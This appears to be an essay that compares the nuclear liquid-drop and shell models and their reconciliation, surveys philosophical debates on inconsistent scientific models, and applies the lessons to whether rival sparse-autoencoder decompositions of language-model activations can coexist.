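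The drop model also explains fission. Suppose a uranium-238 nucleus splits in half. Two small drops have more surface than one large drop, which raises the surface energy by about 179 MeV with the coefficients above. But the two groups of protons are now far apart, which lowers the electric energy by about 369 MeV. The split therefore releases roughly 190 MeV.

A uranium nucleus doesn't split immediately because it has to stretch first, and stretching it slightly takes energy. If a sphere stretches by a small amount α at constant volume, its surface energy rises by the fraction 2α²/5 and its electric energy falls by the fraction α²/5. The sphere therefore resists stretching as long as its electric energy is less than twice its surface energy. In uranium-238, the electric energy is 978 MeV and twice the surface energy is 1,375 MeV, so the nucleus resists. If it stretches further, a neck forms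 and narrows, and electric repulsion pushes the two parts apart. A nucleus can get over this energy barrier if an incoming neutron supplies the energy, or it can pass through by quantum tunneling.

### Nucleons in separate orbits

The shell model draws on the theory of atoms, in which electrons occupy levels of definite energy around the nucleus. Nucleons have no central body to orbit, so in the model each one moves independently in a potential well formed by the combined attraction of all the nucleons. This well is a region of low energy with a fairly flat bottom and steep sides.

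The levels in the well come in groups separated by gaps. When a group is full, the next nucleon has to go into a much higher level, where it is only weakly bound. Nuclei with exactly enough protons or neutrons to fill a group should therefore be unusually stable. Experiments show this stability at 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 protons or neutrons, which physicists call the magic numbers.

The simplest wells give the wrong magic numbers. In a parabolic well, the nth group has room for n(n + 1) nucleons of one kind, or 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42. The running totals are 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112, so only the first three are right. Changing the shape of the well doesn't help much. Macmillan Learning's *Finding the Correct Shell Model* describes a well that gives 2, 8, 20, 40, 70, 92 and 138, also missing 50.

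According to the American Physical Society (APS), Maria Goeppert Mayer realized that the shell model needed spin-orbit coupling when Enrico Fermi asked her whether there was any evidence of it. She published the result in 1949, as did Hans Jensen and his colleagues, who had reached it independently. Spin-orbit coupling makes a nucleon's energy depend on whether its spin, which is ½, points the same way as its orbital angular momentum or the opposite way. A level with orbital angular momentum l splits in two, with total angular momentum j equal to l + ½ or l − ½, and each of the new levels can hold 2j + 1 nucleons. In nuclei, the level with the larger j has the lower energy, and the split widens as l increases.

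The level with the highest l in each group therefore moves most. In the fourth group that level has l = 3, and its lower part, with j = 7/2, holds eight nucleons. It drops far enough to form a group of its own, which gives 20 + 8 = 28. In the fifth group the level with j = 9/2 holds ten nucleons and drops to join the group below, which gives 40 + 10 = 50. The same step in the next two groups gives 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

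Mayer and Jensen's scheme also predicts the spins of nuclei. These are separate measurements, so they test the scheme even if the strong coupling was chosen because it gave the right numbers. Angular momenta cancel in a full level, so a nucleus with one nucleon outside a full group, or one missing from it, should have a spin equal to the j of the level that holds the extra nucleon or the gap. Oxygen-17 has one neutron outside the full group of eight, in a level with j = 5/2, and its spin is 5/2. Neodymium-143 has one neutron more than 82 and a spin of 7/2, as predicted. Lead-207 is one neutron short of 126, the gap is in a level with j = ½, and the measured spin is ½. The liquid-drop formula contains no orbits and predicts none of these spins.

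The simple version of the shell model works best near the magic numbers. Further away, several nucleons outside full groups interact, and the number of arrangements that a calculation has to mix grows very quickly. Inglis reported that such calculations often systematically underestimated the electric quadrupole moment, which measures how far the charge distribution departs from a sphere and is large only when many nucleons move together.

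### The errors of the drop formula

The drop formula describes uranium-238 better than lead-208, even though uranium-238 is heavier and more complicated. With the same coefficients, the formula gives a binding energy of 1,800.6 MeV for uranium-238. The measured value, which Scalesi, Duguet and Somà (2026) use as a benchmark in *The iconic 238U*, is 1,801.7 MeV. The error is about 1 MeV, compared with nearly 14 MeV for lead-208. The error is larger for lead-208 because that nucleus is "doubly magic", with 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Uranium-238 has 92 protons and 146 neutrons, and neither is a magic number.

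Royer and Gautier list calculated shell energies, the extra binding a nucleus should get from the arrangement of its levels. In lead, this extra binding grows from 8.2 MeV with 120 neutrons to 12.8 MeV with 126. In radium-226, which has six more protons and twelve more neutrons than lead-208, it is only 0.3 MeV. Adding the 12.8 MeV to the drop energy of lead-208 gives 1,635.4 MeV, within 1 MeV of the measured value. Over all 1,522 nuclei, adding the shell energies cut the typical error (the root-mean-square deviation) from 2.92 to 1.26 MeV for a formula with only volume, surface and electric terms, where the volume and surface terms already allowed for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

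Those shell energies come from theory, but the pattern is also present in the measurements. *Shell structure from nuclear observables* subtracts a drop energy from measured binding energies, and what remains peaks at the magic numbers.<br>

However, the magic numbers don't hold for every nucleus. *Shell structure from nuclear observables* (2016) reports that the signs of a full group of neutrons are missing in some light nuclei, including beryllium-12, which has 8 neutrons, and magnesium-32, which has 20.

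### Where the two pictures conflict

The liquid-drop model treats a nucleus like a drop of water, in which nucleons constantly collide with their neighbours. Their free path, the distance they travel between collisions, is much shorter than the nucleus is wide, so no nucleon has an orbit of its own. In 1936 Niels Bohr used this picture to explain how a neutron that strikes a nucleus quickly shares its energy among all the nucleons, forming a compound nucleus.

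In the shell model, a nucleon has to cross the nucleus without being knocked off course. Otherwise it would not stay in one level long enough for the level to have a definite energy, and there would be no groups and no magic numbers. HyperPhysics' *Pauli Principle Influence in Nuclear Models* points out that the evidence for shells was surprising because such densely packed, strongly interacting particles should keep colliding. Physicists were still discussing the relative merits of the compound nucleus and the shell model in 1950–51. *Interview of Victor Weisskopf* (Weiner and Lubkin, 1966), a conversation with one of the physicists involved, touches on this discussion.

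The two models attribute different motions to the same nucleons. In Lisciandra and Korbmacher's terms, this is a conflict between core assumptions, but it does not affect every use of the models. The binding-energy formula requires a constant density, a short-range force and a surface. It contains no collision rate, so a fluid whose particles hardly ever collided could also obey it. The formula and the level scheme for lead-208 are therefore compatible, and they conflict only when each is combined with its usual account of how nucleons move.

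The exclusion principle removes much of that contradiction, as Negele explains in *Nuclear mean-field theory* (1985). When two nucleons collide, each has to end up in a new state, and one can gain only as much energy as the other loses. In a nucleus at its lowest energy, the low states are already full, so the nucleon that loses energy has no empty state to enter. The collision therefore can't take place, however strong the force is. Two nucleons can still jump briefly into empty high-energy states, but quantum mechanics limits how long they can stay there, which confines the disturbance to short distances. The result looks like a set of independent particles with "little holes punched in it" wherever two of them come very close.

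Nucleons can therefore move almost freely, as the shell model assumes, even if the forces between them are strong. They move less freely when a neutron arrives from outside, because its extra energy makes empty states available and so makes collisions more likely. This is why Bohr's picture describes nuclear reactions better than it describes a nucleus in its ground state.

Negele could also point to quantitative successes of mean-field theory, in which each nucleon moves in the average field of the others and an adjusted force accounts for what happens when two nucleons come close. Its calculations gave the charge radii of nuclei to within 0.05 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), or about 1%. They predicted how electrons scatter off lead-208 over a range in which the intensity falls by a factor of 10¹¹. They also correctly predicted that samarium-148 is spherical and that samarium-152,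 with only four more neutrons, is not.

### Models that combine the two

Many nuclei far from the magic numbers are shaped like a rugby ball. They rotate, and their energies increase in proportion to J(J + 1), where J is the angular momentum, as they do for a rotating molecule. In the 1950s Aage Bohr, Ben Mottelson and Sven Gösta Nilsson accounted for this with a collective model, in which nucleons move independently inside a drop with a movable surface. In *Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles*, Sun, Ekström and colleagues (2024) recall that others showed how deformed nuclei can also arise within the ordinary spherical shell model.

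Nilsson's version of the shell model replaces the round well with a stretched one and recalculates the levels. Adding up the energies of the occupied levels for each amount of stretching shows which shape has the lowest energy. The first calculations of rotation overestimated how hard nuclei are to set spinning, giving about the value for a rigid body. Agreement with measurements improved once physicists included the tendency of nucleons to form pairs with opposite angular momenta.

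Another model, the cluster model, describes some light nuclei as resembling molecules whose parts are small groups of nucleons, often alpha particles (two protons and two neutrons). Beryllium-8, for example, splits into two alpha particles. Negele shows the same split in a mean-field calculation, which starts from nucleons in individual states, so the boundary between the models is not sharp here either.

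Fission gave physicists a reason to combine the drop and shell models in one calculation. Measurements on plutonium-240 showed that neutrons caused fission only at certain energies, which came in narrow clusters. V. M. Strutinsky and others explained the clusters by an energy barrier with two humps and a dip between them where the nucleus can stay for a time. The drop model alone gives a barrier with only one hump. A shell model of a stretched nucleus produces bumps in the energy, because some levels rise and others fall as the nucleus lengthens, and nucleons switch levels where these cross. But the sum of the level energies keeps rising, so the nucleus would never split, because nothing in the shell model corresponds to the narrowing neck of a drop.

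Strutinsky's method takes the average trend from the drop and the bumps from the shells:

E = E(drop) + [sum of the occupied levels − smoothed sum]

Here E is the total energy of the nucleus for a given shape, and a lower E means tighter binding. The smoothed sum spreads each level over a range of energies about as wide as the gap between groups, so that the groups disappear. Subtracting this sum removes the unreliable part of the shell model's energy and leaves only the effect of the grouping. It also avoids counting the bulk of the energy twice. At a magic number the occupied levels lie lower than the smooth average, so the bracket is negative and the nucleus is more tightly bound. Inglis called the resulting theory of the barrier "an artificial mixture of the best features of both theories".

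### How accurate the mixture is

Physicists soon applied the same method to the masses of all nuclei. In *The 1992 FRDM mass model and unstable nuclei*, Möller and Nix (1993) compared its two parts with the data separately. For 1,654 nuclei, they subtracted the drop energy of a sphere from the measured mass and compared the remainder with the calculated shell correction. Their model's typical error was 0.669 MeV.

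Möller, Myers and colleagues (2012), in *New Finite-Range Droplet Mass Model and Equation-of-State Parameters*, reduced the error to 0.570 MeV for 2,149 nuclei after adjusting nine constants in the drop part. The error was 0.562 MeV for 154 other nuclei whose masses had not been available for the fit, so the accuracy did not come only from fitting. They also found that some nuclei with 56 neutrons and about 40 protons are up to 2 MeV more tightly bound than the model predicts. Adjusting the constants could not fix this, because nothing in the model can widen the gap between levels in that region alone.

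The figures are now lower. Ye and Wan (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid nuclear mass prediction based on term-by-term model discrepancies*, give 0.284 MeV for WS4, a widely used model that combines a drop energy with Strutinsky's correction. They trained a small neural network to set the weights, for each nucleus, of WS4 and a second model, DZ10, which treats shells differently. The combination reached 0.232 MeV. A fixed average of the two models did worse than WS4 alone, so the gain came from learning where each one is reliable. DZ10 got most weight near some of the magic numbers, especially 82 neutrons.

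Machine learning can reduce the error on known masses further. Agrawal (2025), in *Conflation of Ensemble-Learned Nuclear Mass Models for Enhanced Precision*, corrected six models in this way and averaged them, which gave an error of about 0.065 MeV over all measured masses. Predicting the masses of new nuclei is harder. In *Further exploration of the machine-learning-based nuclear mass table* (2026), four corrected models had errors of 0.51 to 0.58 MeV on newly measured nuclei, and their average had an error of 0.47 MeV. Ye and Wan note that the predictions of different models can diverge by several dozen MeV far from the measured region, towards nuclei with as many neutrons as they can hold.

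Ye and Wan also compare how WS4 and DZ10 decompose the binding energy into volume, surface, electric and other terms. For neodymium, the surface terms differ by roughly 50 to 100 MeV. The volume terms differ by about the same amount in the opposite direction, so the differences cancel for the measured nuclei. Ye and Wan say they cannot tell which model's terms are more reliable. Royer and Gautier met the same problem within one formula. When they added two terms, the surface coefficient fell from 17.4 to 11.3 MeV, but the typical error fell only from 0.584 to 0.57 MeV. They left the extra terms out because the coefficients had become unstable.

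These sums have nearly the same total but different parts, like rival dictionaries for one activation. Masses alone can leave the division of the energy open, but a different kind of measurement can narrow it down. Fission barriers, for example, depend on the surface energy, because it affects how hard it is to stretch a nucleus. Möller and Nix report that the ordinary drop model predicts much too high a fission barrier for nuclei with about 100 nucleons. A version whose surface term accounts for the range of the nuclear force gives about 40 MeV, in good agreement with experiment.

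### Calculating nuclei from the forces

Physicists are now much closer to the understanding that Goeppert Mayer hoped for. In an *ab initio* ("from the beginning") calculation, they start with the forces between two and three nucleons and solve the quantum equations for the whole nucleus to a controlled approximation. They derive the forces from chiral effective field theory, which ties them to the theory of quarks, and fix the remaining constants mainly with data on light nuclei. According to *Ab Initio Nuclear Theory for Heavy Nuclei* (2026), one consistent set of forces can now describe nuclei with 2 to about 208 nucleons, as well as infinite nuclear matter, an idealised substance that resembles the interior of a very large drop.

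Sun and colleagues calculated neon isotopes with 20 to 30 nucleons. They obtained both the bulk of the binding energy, which comes from interactions between nearby nucleons, and the rotation of the whole nucleus, which involves many nucleons and far less energy. In magnesium-34, for example, the lowest rotational state is above the ground state by only 0.26% of the binding energy. They also found that spherical and deformed shapes coexist in neon-30, which has 20 neutrons. This suggests that 20 is no longer a magic number there.

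Lead-208 directly tests whether one calculation can produce both kinds of behaviour. Its first excited state is a vibration of the whole nucleus, as one expects from a drop. Another low-lying state arises when a single neutron moves from one shell-model level to another. Bonaiti and colleagues calculated the energies of both states from a force whose constants had been fitted only to nuclei with up to four nucleons, and both agreed well with experiment. They estimate that the same force would make the total binding energy about 2% (more than 30 MeV) too large. They also point out that the energies of individual shell-model orbits, unlike those of the nucleus's actual states, depend on the model and can't be observed.

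In August 2026 Scalesi and colleagues published the first such calculation of uranium-238, which is both heavy and deformed. They began with nucleons moving independently in a stretched average field. As they made the calculation more complete, the expected rugby-ball shape stopped being a minimum of the energy. The shape returned once they added the correlations between nucleons, and its deformation was compatible with experiment. The calculated binding energy was 1,860.8 MeV, about 3% too high, and the charge radius was 5.4% too small. Using a second model of the nuclear force reduced the error in the radius to 0.4%.

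The drop formula still predicts the binding energy of uranium-238 more accurately than a calculation from the forces, with an error of about 1 MeV compared with 59 MeV. It benefits from constants fitted to heavy nuclei, and it takes a minute with a pocket calculator. The calculation from the forces also gives the shape and radius of the nucleus, and it shows how independent motion and collective deformation arise in the same nucleus. It does not yet reach the more stretched state in the dip between the two humps of the fission barrier. Scalesi and colleagues had to discard their results for such large deformations because present computers can't handle enough of the three-nucleon force to make them reliable.

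## What the coexistence of nuclear models shows

Martínez Ordaz (2019), in *Applications of Paraconsistent Tools in the Study of Tolerance Towards Contradictions*, counts 31 successful models of the nucleus, each internally consistent. Some start from individual nucleons, some from properties of the nucleus as a whole, and some mix the two. Philosophers disagree about what this variety means, and their disagreement affects what we can infer about neural networks from the nuclear case. If the models are only tools, their coexistence is no precedent for the idea that conflicting descriptions of one system can all be correct.

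### Success without truth

Realists usually argue that if a model predicts well in many different cases, the best explanation is that it is at least roughly right about its target. Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that we cannot draw this inference from the nuclear models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, she pointed out that each model accounts only for particular kinds of data and has its own problems. The liquid-drop model predicts well even though it treats the nucleus as a classical object, which physicists know it is not. The shell model correctly treats the nucleus as a quantum object, but it does not always predict or explain the data successfully.

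Morrison was arguing against Ronald Giere, the first contemporary philosopher to apply perspectivism to science. Perspectivism is the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some perspective, though it is knowledge of a world that exists independently. Giere began with instruments. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Both are images of a real brain, but what each shows depends on what the scanner can detect.

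Giere thought that theories work the same way. Scientists build models that pick out some features of the world and leave out the rest, depending on their purposes. In his view a good model is similar to its target in the respects, and to the degree, that its users need, rather than true. He also held that a claim can be true only within a perspective. *Examining Scientific Perspectivism*, a thesis on Giere's work, concludes that the argument from instruments fails and that his case depends entirely on whether his account of theories and models holds up.

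The nucleus is a hard test for perspectivism. A perspectivist would have to hold that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the drop model and a quantum object from that of the shell model. But physicists do not consider these perspectives equally good. They know that the nucleus is a quantum object, so if they keep the drop model, it must be for its predictions. Instrumentalists treat models this way, which is why Morrison called perspectivism about the nucleus "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

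The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Giere's behalf that Morrison assumes the nucleus has a definite structure we can discuss apart from any model, an assumption Giere rejects. He held that scientists compare their models only with less abstract models, such as models of data, and never directly with the world.

This reply limits what Giere can explain. He can explain why two models differ if each selects different properties of one object, as the two scans do. But he can't explain in this way why two models attribute incompatible properties to one object, because the object can't have both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perspectivists still need to explain such cases.

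The physics suggests judging a model's claims separately, whereas both sides treat a model as something one has to believe or reject as a whole. The binding-energy formula, for example, doesn't require the nucleus to be a classical fluid, so its success supports some of the ideas associated with the drop model and not others. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, describes a realist who judges models this way. This realist holds that the drop model is approximately right about how fission releases energy but wrong to represent the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid.

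Morrison is right that a model's success does not make the whole model true, but the parts responsible for that success may still be true, so the model need not be just a tool. Physicists can now check some of these parts against calculations that start from the forces between nucleons.

### An argument in eight steps

Massimi shares Morrison's worries about Giere, but thinks that the case against perspectivism rests on assumptions a realist can refuse. To bring them out, she writes the argument in eight steps. In simpler words, they are:

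1. Realism holds that scientific theories, understood as families of models, are approximately true.
2. A model is true when it represents its target partially but accurately.
3. Perspectivism holds that one model represents a system in one way from the perspective of one theory, while another model represents it differently from the perspective of another theory.
4. So, for a perspectivist, different models give different accurate, partial representations of one system.
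5. Different accurate representations need different states of affairs to make them true.
6. Different states of affairs give the same things different essential properties.
7. So it is inconsistent to suppose that several such models accurately represent one system.
8. So realism and perspectivism are incompatible.

Massimi finds two hidden premises behind step 2. The first, which she calls representing-as-mapping, leads to step 4. It holds that some features of an accurate model correspond one to one with states of affairs in the target. The second, truth-by-truthmakers, leads to step 5. It holds that these states of affairs give things their essential properties, and so make the model's claims true. An essential property is part of what a thing is, not just something that happens to be true of it.

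She objects to the mapping premise using the example of the Forth Bridge in Scotland. An engineer's model matches the bridge part by part, but so do the toy her son built from Meccano and the picture on a postage stamp. The toy and the stamp are not scientific models, so mapping cannot be what makes something a scientific model.

She argues against truthmakers using the sentence "Phlogiston is released in the combustion of metals", which eighteenth-century chemists considered true. If it was true within their perspective, some state of affairs must have made it true. No actual state of affairs could have, because phlogiston does not exist. If fictional states of affairs are allowed, phlogiston passes the same test as oxygen, and the test no longer helps a realist.

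Neither objection removes the problem. The bridge example shows that mapping isn't enough to make something a scientific model, but the argument requires only that accurate models match their targets in some respects. A realist can reply to the phlogiston example that the chemists' claims were false, so nothing has to make them true.

A referee suggested to Massimi that the hidden premises may be unnecessary, since two models can contradict each other by making incompatible claims about one target. She answered that someone who treats models as fictions can avoid the contradiction, but only by giving up realism. She is right, but a realist still faces the contradiction. For example, the claims that nucleons in lead-208 constantly collide and that they hardly ever collide cannot both be true of the same state, whether or not either describes an essential property.

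The argument is weaker between steps 6 and 7, because the properties in step 6 are only different, whereas step 7 requires them to be incompatible. A nucleus can have both a surface energy and a set of energy levels. Similarly, the philosophers Rueger and Chakravartty treat such properties as relations or dispositions, which need not conflict. When two claims are incompatible, as the claims about collisions are, someone has to find out which is wrong or when each holds. Nuclear physicists did this by working out what the exclusion principle implies for collisions.

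### Models that explore possibilities

Massimi proposes that scientists use some models to explore what is possible, without expecting each one to match something actual. She calls these perspectival models and takes her examples from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Physicists there have looked for the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a hypothetical partner.

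One version of the theory has about 120 adjustable quantities, too many to explore exhaustively. Physicists work with a reduced version with 19, but they can't try every combination of those 19 either. In 2015 the team running ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, selected 310,327 combinations from a pool of 500 million. Each combination specifies the masses of the hypothetical particles and how they decay. Many of the combinations contradict each other. For instance, the Higgsino, one of these particles, has a mass of 2,800 GeV (billion electronvolts) in one combination and 4,000 GeV in another.

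These contradictions do no harm, because nobody asserts that any particular combination is correct. Physicists use the whole collection to find out which possibilities the data rule out. In a related search with another detector, CMS, physicists calculated how many additional events each candidate would have produced. They excluded a candidate if, assuming it was correct, the chance of seeing as few events as they did was below 5%. Massimi thinks excluding every candidate would still be progress.

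This is a convincing account of the collider searches, but it doesn't explain the coexistence of the drop and shell models. Massimi distinguishes perspectival models from models of phenomena that scientists already know to exist, and nuclei and their binding energies are such phenomena. Physicists also didn't keep both models for decades in the hope of excluding one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the account would have a narrow scope if it applied only to models that scientists use to eliminate possible explanations.

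The collider case fits SAEs trained from different seeds better. A referee objected that the collider models are not a plurality, because they share one theory and differ only in its parameter values. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are alike in the same way. Massimi replied that different values still produce incompatible descriptions of the same particle, and one can accept this for SAEs too if each comes with the claim that its features are the variables the network uses. Researchers would then train many SAEs to generate hypotheses, and test the hypotheses to discard most of them.

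That is a good reason to train several SAEs, but not to keep them all. No physicist at the collider thinks the Higgsino has different masses from different perspectives. To copy the physicists' procedure, interpretability researchers would also need a test that a dictionary could fail. Reconstruction error is a poor test because dictionaries with different features can reconstruct activations about equally well.

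### Claims that survive outside one perspective

Massimi returned to the nucleus in her 2022 book *Perspectival Realism*. There, a perspective is the practice of a real scientific community at a particular time, including its claims, its instruments and techniques, and its standards for deciding whether those are reliable. Ritchie's 2023 review, *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, describes how several such communities contributed to the shell model.

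Early twentieth-century meteorologists sent up balloons and found that the proportions of gases in the lower atmosphere did not vary with altitude. Scientists studying rocks and meteorites found that nuclei with certain numbers of neutrons were common in both. Together, such results showed a stable pattern in the abundance of isotopes. The shell model then explained why some nuclei are more stable than others.

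Massimi calls models "inferential blueprints" because different communities can use them to draw conclusions, as builders in different trades use one plan. For example, physicists can infer from the shell model that if nucleons occupy levels, nuclei with magic numbers will be stable. Within one perspective, this is only a conditional claim about what may be the case, but it becomes knowledge once it survives checks from other perspectives. The shell model's claims agreed with abundances measured by other communities, and later models kept the spin-orbit coupling that explains the magic numbers.

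According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Massimi holds that a claim is true if it corresponds to how the world is, and that only its justification depends on a perspective. This makes her view more realist than Giere's, but the reviewers think it also undermines the compromise she wants. Her view is realist because it holds that the world contains lawlike dependencies, such as the one between the number of protons in a nucleus and its stability, that do not depend on any perspective. Her realism therefore comes from the part of her view that is not perspectival, and the rest need not be realist.

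Ritchie raises a similar difficulty about phenomena, which Massimi defines partly by the inferences that scientific communities can make. If the dependencies are already in the world, Ritchie asks, why not say that scientists simply discover aspects of them?

In a critical notice of Massimi's *Perspectival Realism*, published under the same title, Potochnik questions whether communities really check each other's claims in the way Massimi describes. Massimi defines a perspective so broadly that it includes methods and standards of justification. Scientists who come to agree may have shared many of these from the start, in which case the difference between their perspectives may not be what produces the knowledge.

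Potochnik also doubts that science has to converge. She cites Helen Longino's study of research on aggression, in which behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists defined aggression in different ways that suited their tools and aims. The fields had no obvious need to settle on one definition. Aggression research is a better precedent for lasting pluralism than the nuclear models are. But because the definitions differ, the findings may concern different things and may not contradict each other.

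Massimi's nuclear case is a sensible guide to which claims to believe, whatever one calls her position. For networks, it would mean favouring claims on which methods with different assumptions agree. Finding a feature again with another seed is a weak check of this kind, because both runs use the same data and assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so they may make the same mistakes. The check still has some value, since almost all the stable features disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's learned weights with random ones. A stronger check would use a method that does not assume sparsity, such as changing a single property of the input and observing how the network's behaviour changes.

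### Reasoning with both models

Inconsistent models are a problem even for people who do not care about realism. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. A physicist who used all the assumptions of the drop and shell models together could therefore "prove" any value for the binding energy of lead-208.

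*Keeping Globally Inconsistent Scientific Theories Locally Consistent* (Friend and Martínez-Ordaz, 2018) explains how physicists can avoid this with a method called chunk and permeate. The reasoner sorts the premises into internally consistent chunks and reasons normally within each one. Only selected conclusions may pass from one chunk to another. The paper adds diagrams that help the reasoner decide where to separate the premises.

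The diagrams show whether statements that are compatible in pairs can all be true together. Martínez Ordaz's thesis illustrates this with three speakers who each make only one statement. Plato says that everything Socrates says is true, Socrates says that everything Aristotle says is true, and Aristotle says that everything Plato says is false. If Aristotle is right, then Plato is wrong, so Socrates is wrong, and so Aristotle is wrong. If Aristotle is wrong, then Plato is right, so Socrates is right, and so Aristotle is right. Any two of the statements are compatible, but no assignment of true and false works for all three.

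The thesis then applies the method to helium-4, which has two protons and two neutrons. The drop model's assumptions, the shell model's assumptions, facts about helium-4, experimental results and the final predictions each have their own chunk. To find the binding energy, the reasoner treats the shell model as true and the drop model as false, compares the result with experiment, and passes on only that result. To predict fission, the reasoner treats the drop model as true and the shell model as false. The final chunk contains predictions from both models but none of their conflicting assumptions.

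Helium-4 is an odd choice because it does not undergo fission as uranium does. Splitting it in half requires about 24 MeV. It is also too small to behave much like a drop. With Royer and Gautier's coefficients, the drop formula gives it a binding energy of 22.6 MeV, but the measured value is 28.3 MeV. The mass models that physicists use combine a drop energy and a shell correction for every nucleus, whereas Martínez Ordaz describes physicists as using the shell model for the binding energies of magic nuclei and the drop model for the rest.

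Strutinsky's correction would have been a better illustration. In it, physicists use only the effect of the shells from the shell model and discard the model's total energy, which they have reason to distrust.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such reasoning amounts to accepting a contradiction. In *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, Martínez-Ordaz (2017) argues against Kevin Davey, who holds that scientists isolate inconsistencies and never tolerate them. The helium example seems to fit Davey's description better, because at each stage the reasoner treats one of the models as false.

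Interpretability researchers could separate their premises in the same way. Suppose they predict from one dictionary that strengthening a certain direction will make a language model answer in French. They can test that prediction and use it alongside predictions from another dictionary, without passing on the claim that the first dictionary lists all the variables the network uses. This would work for any two dictionaries, including two that differ only in their random seed. But it would only stop a contradiction from spreading, and would provide no evidence that either dictionary correctly describes the network. Without something like Strutinsky's reason for distrusting part of a result, researchers would also have to choose what to pass on by trial and error.

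### Dividing the work between decompositions

The four questions from the start of this inquiry have fairly clear answers for the drop and shell models. Nobody can translate one model into the other without loss, because the drop formula contains no orbits from which to work out the spin of lead-207. A fuller theory increasingly explains when each model works. The models mostly account for different phenomena, although physicists need both to explain the details of fission. Each also makes predictions that can be wrong, as the drop formula's prediction for lead-208 is.

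Physicists can also predict where such failures will occur. They expect the drop formula to be least accurate near the magic numbers, and the shell model explains why. Where each model works is therefore something physicists have discovered about nuclei, and it holds for nuclei they have not yet measured.

Two SAEs with different seeds lack this kind of division. They rest on the same idea about activations and are trained for the same task. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia 160M, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and the other did not. The first may therefore be more useful for studying legal citations, but its seed doesn't explain why, and nobody could have predicted which SAE would contain the feature.

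The counterpart to such runs in nuclear physics is the mass formulas, rather than the drop and shell models, because the formulas agree on the total energy but divide it differently among their terms. When two formulas give different surface energies, physicists look for another kind of measurement, such as a fission barrier, or avoid reading too much into the individual terms, rather than conclude that the nucleus has two surface energies.

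The precedent does not help with the XOR network either, because neither of the network's two rival algorithms succeeds where the other fails.

A more promising pair of decompositions comes from the GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied. One would list the stable features, each with its own direction. The other would be the subspace spanned by the unstable features, with no particular directions singled out. These decompositions rest on different ideas. In the first, the network uses specific directions for specific properties. In the second, an activation's position within the subspace is what matters, and researchers can describe it with any convenient set of axes. The two may also describe different things, because the stable features more often track phrases and constructions, while the unstable ones mostly track spelling.

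One could therefore propose that the stable features explain how GPT-2 handles phrases, and that the subspace explains how it handles spelling. This would be a real division of work only if it passed tests such as these:

- Removing the direction for "so as to" changes what GPT-2 predicts after that phrase, and has little effect on unrelated text.
- Replacing the stable directions with arbitrary axes for the same space makes predictions about phrases worse.
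- Moving an activation from the position typical of words beginning with "Tro" to the position typical of another spelling changes GPT-2's behaviour accordingly.
- The result for spelling is the same whichever run supplied the axes.

The deletion experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues do not settle this, because they measured how much damage removing each kind of feature caused, whereas the proposal predicts which texts the damage should affect. If removing stable features harmed the network's handling of spelling as much as its handling of phrases, the proposed division would be wrong.

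Even if the proposal passed, researchers could not just add the two parts. The stable features fill roughly 80% of the dimensions of activation space and the unstable ones roughly 60%, so the two sets must overlap considerably, and adding their contributions could count some of the activation twice. Strutinsky solved the same problem when combining the drop and shell energies by subtracting the smoothed sum. Researchers would need a similar rule for the part of the activation that both decompositions can describe.

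If they found one, they would have good reason to keep both decompositions, just as physicists keep both nuclear models. But the two would then form a single account of the layer, with one kind of part for phrases and another for spelling. Someone looking for the correct decomposition could reasonably say that this account was it. A successful division of work therefore supports pluralism less than it first appears to.

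### Plurality as a sign of incomplete understanding

According to the textbook *Introduction To Nuclear And Particle Physics*, there are many nuclear models because physicists lacked a fundamental understanding of the nuclear force and so built models to fit particular experimental findings. Most of these models addressed only limited aspects of the data. Morrison also took the variety of models to show that scientific understanding of the nucleus is deficient. If that is the whole explanation, interpretability researchers can cite the nuclear case as an excuse for having several decompositions for now, but not as a reason to be satisfied with that.

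Physicists' incomplete understanding of the nuclear force does not fully explain why they keep several models. National Academies Press' *Nuclear Physics* points out that shell-model calculations can become difficult or impossible, depending on the number of nucleons and shells, and that physicists sometimes want a simpler description anyway. Both reasons remain even when physicists understand the force better. The liquid-drop formula still gives the binding energy of uranium-238 more accurately than a calculation from the forces, and with far less work.

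The exclusion principle has largely resolved the contradiction about collisions. Physicists kept both models, but they did not leave that contradiction unresolved just because each model was useful.

Interpretability researchers have the network's weights and can compute every activation, but they lack a description short enough for a person to understand. This gives pluralists some support. The variety of decompositions did not come from ignorance of a basic force or law, so discovering one will not end that variety, and the best short description may always depend on what one wants to know.

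The same access to the network makes it easier to resolve real conflicts. Nuclear physicists waited decades for calculations that could produce both single-particle and collective behaviour in a heavy nucleus. Interpretability researchers can change an activation and see the result immediately, so if two decompositions predict different results, they usually have no good reason to leave the conflict unresolved. Two explanations that pass every test anyone has thought of are a harder case. The nuclear precedent offers little guidance on it, because the drop and shell models never agreed that closely.

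## Water as a continuous fluid and as molecules

Physicists also use two models of water that seem to contradict each other, but in this case they know much more about why both work. Chakravartty (2010) discusses the models in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*. Physicists model water as a continuous, incompressible medium to explain how it flows or how waves travel through it, and as separate particles in thermal motion to explain how a chemical spreads through it. Taken literally, the two models can't both be right about what water is.

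### From molecules to a fluid

In the continuous model, water has a pressure and a velocity at every point, and the Navier–Stokes equations determine how these change. The equations have no terms for molecules. They contain a few constants that physicists measure, such as viscosity, the strength of the drag between layers of fluid moving at different speeds.

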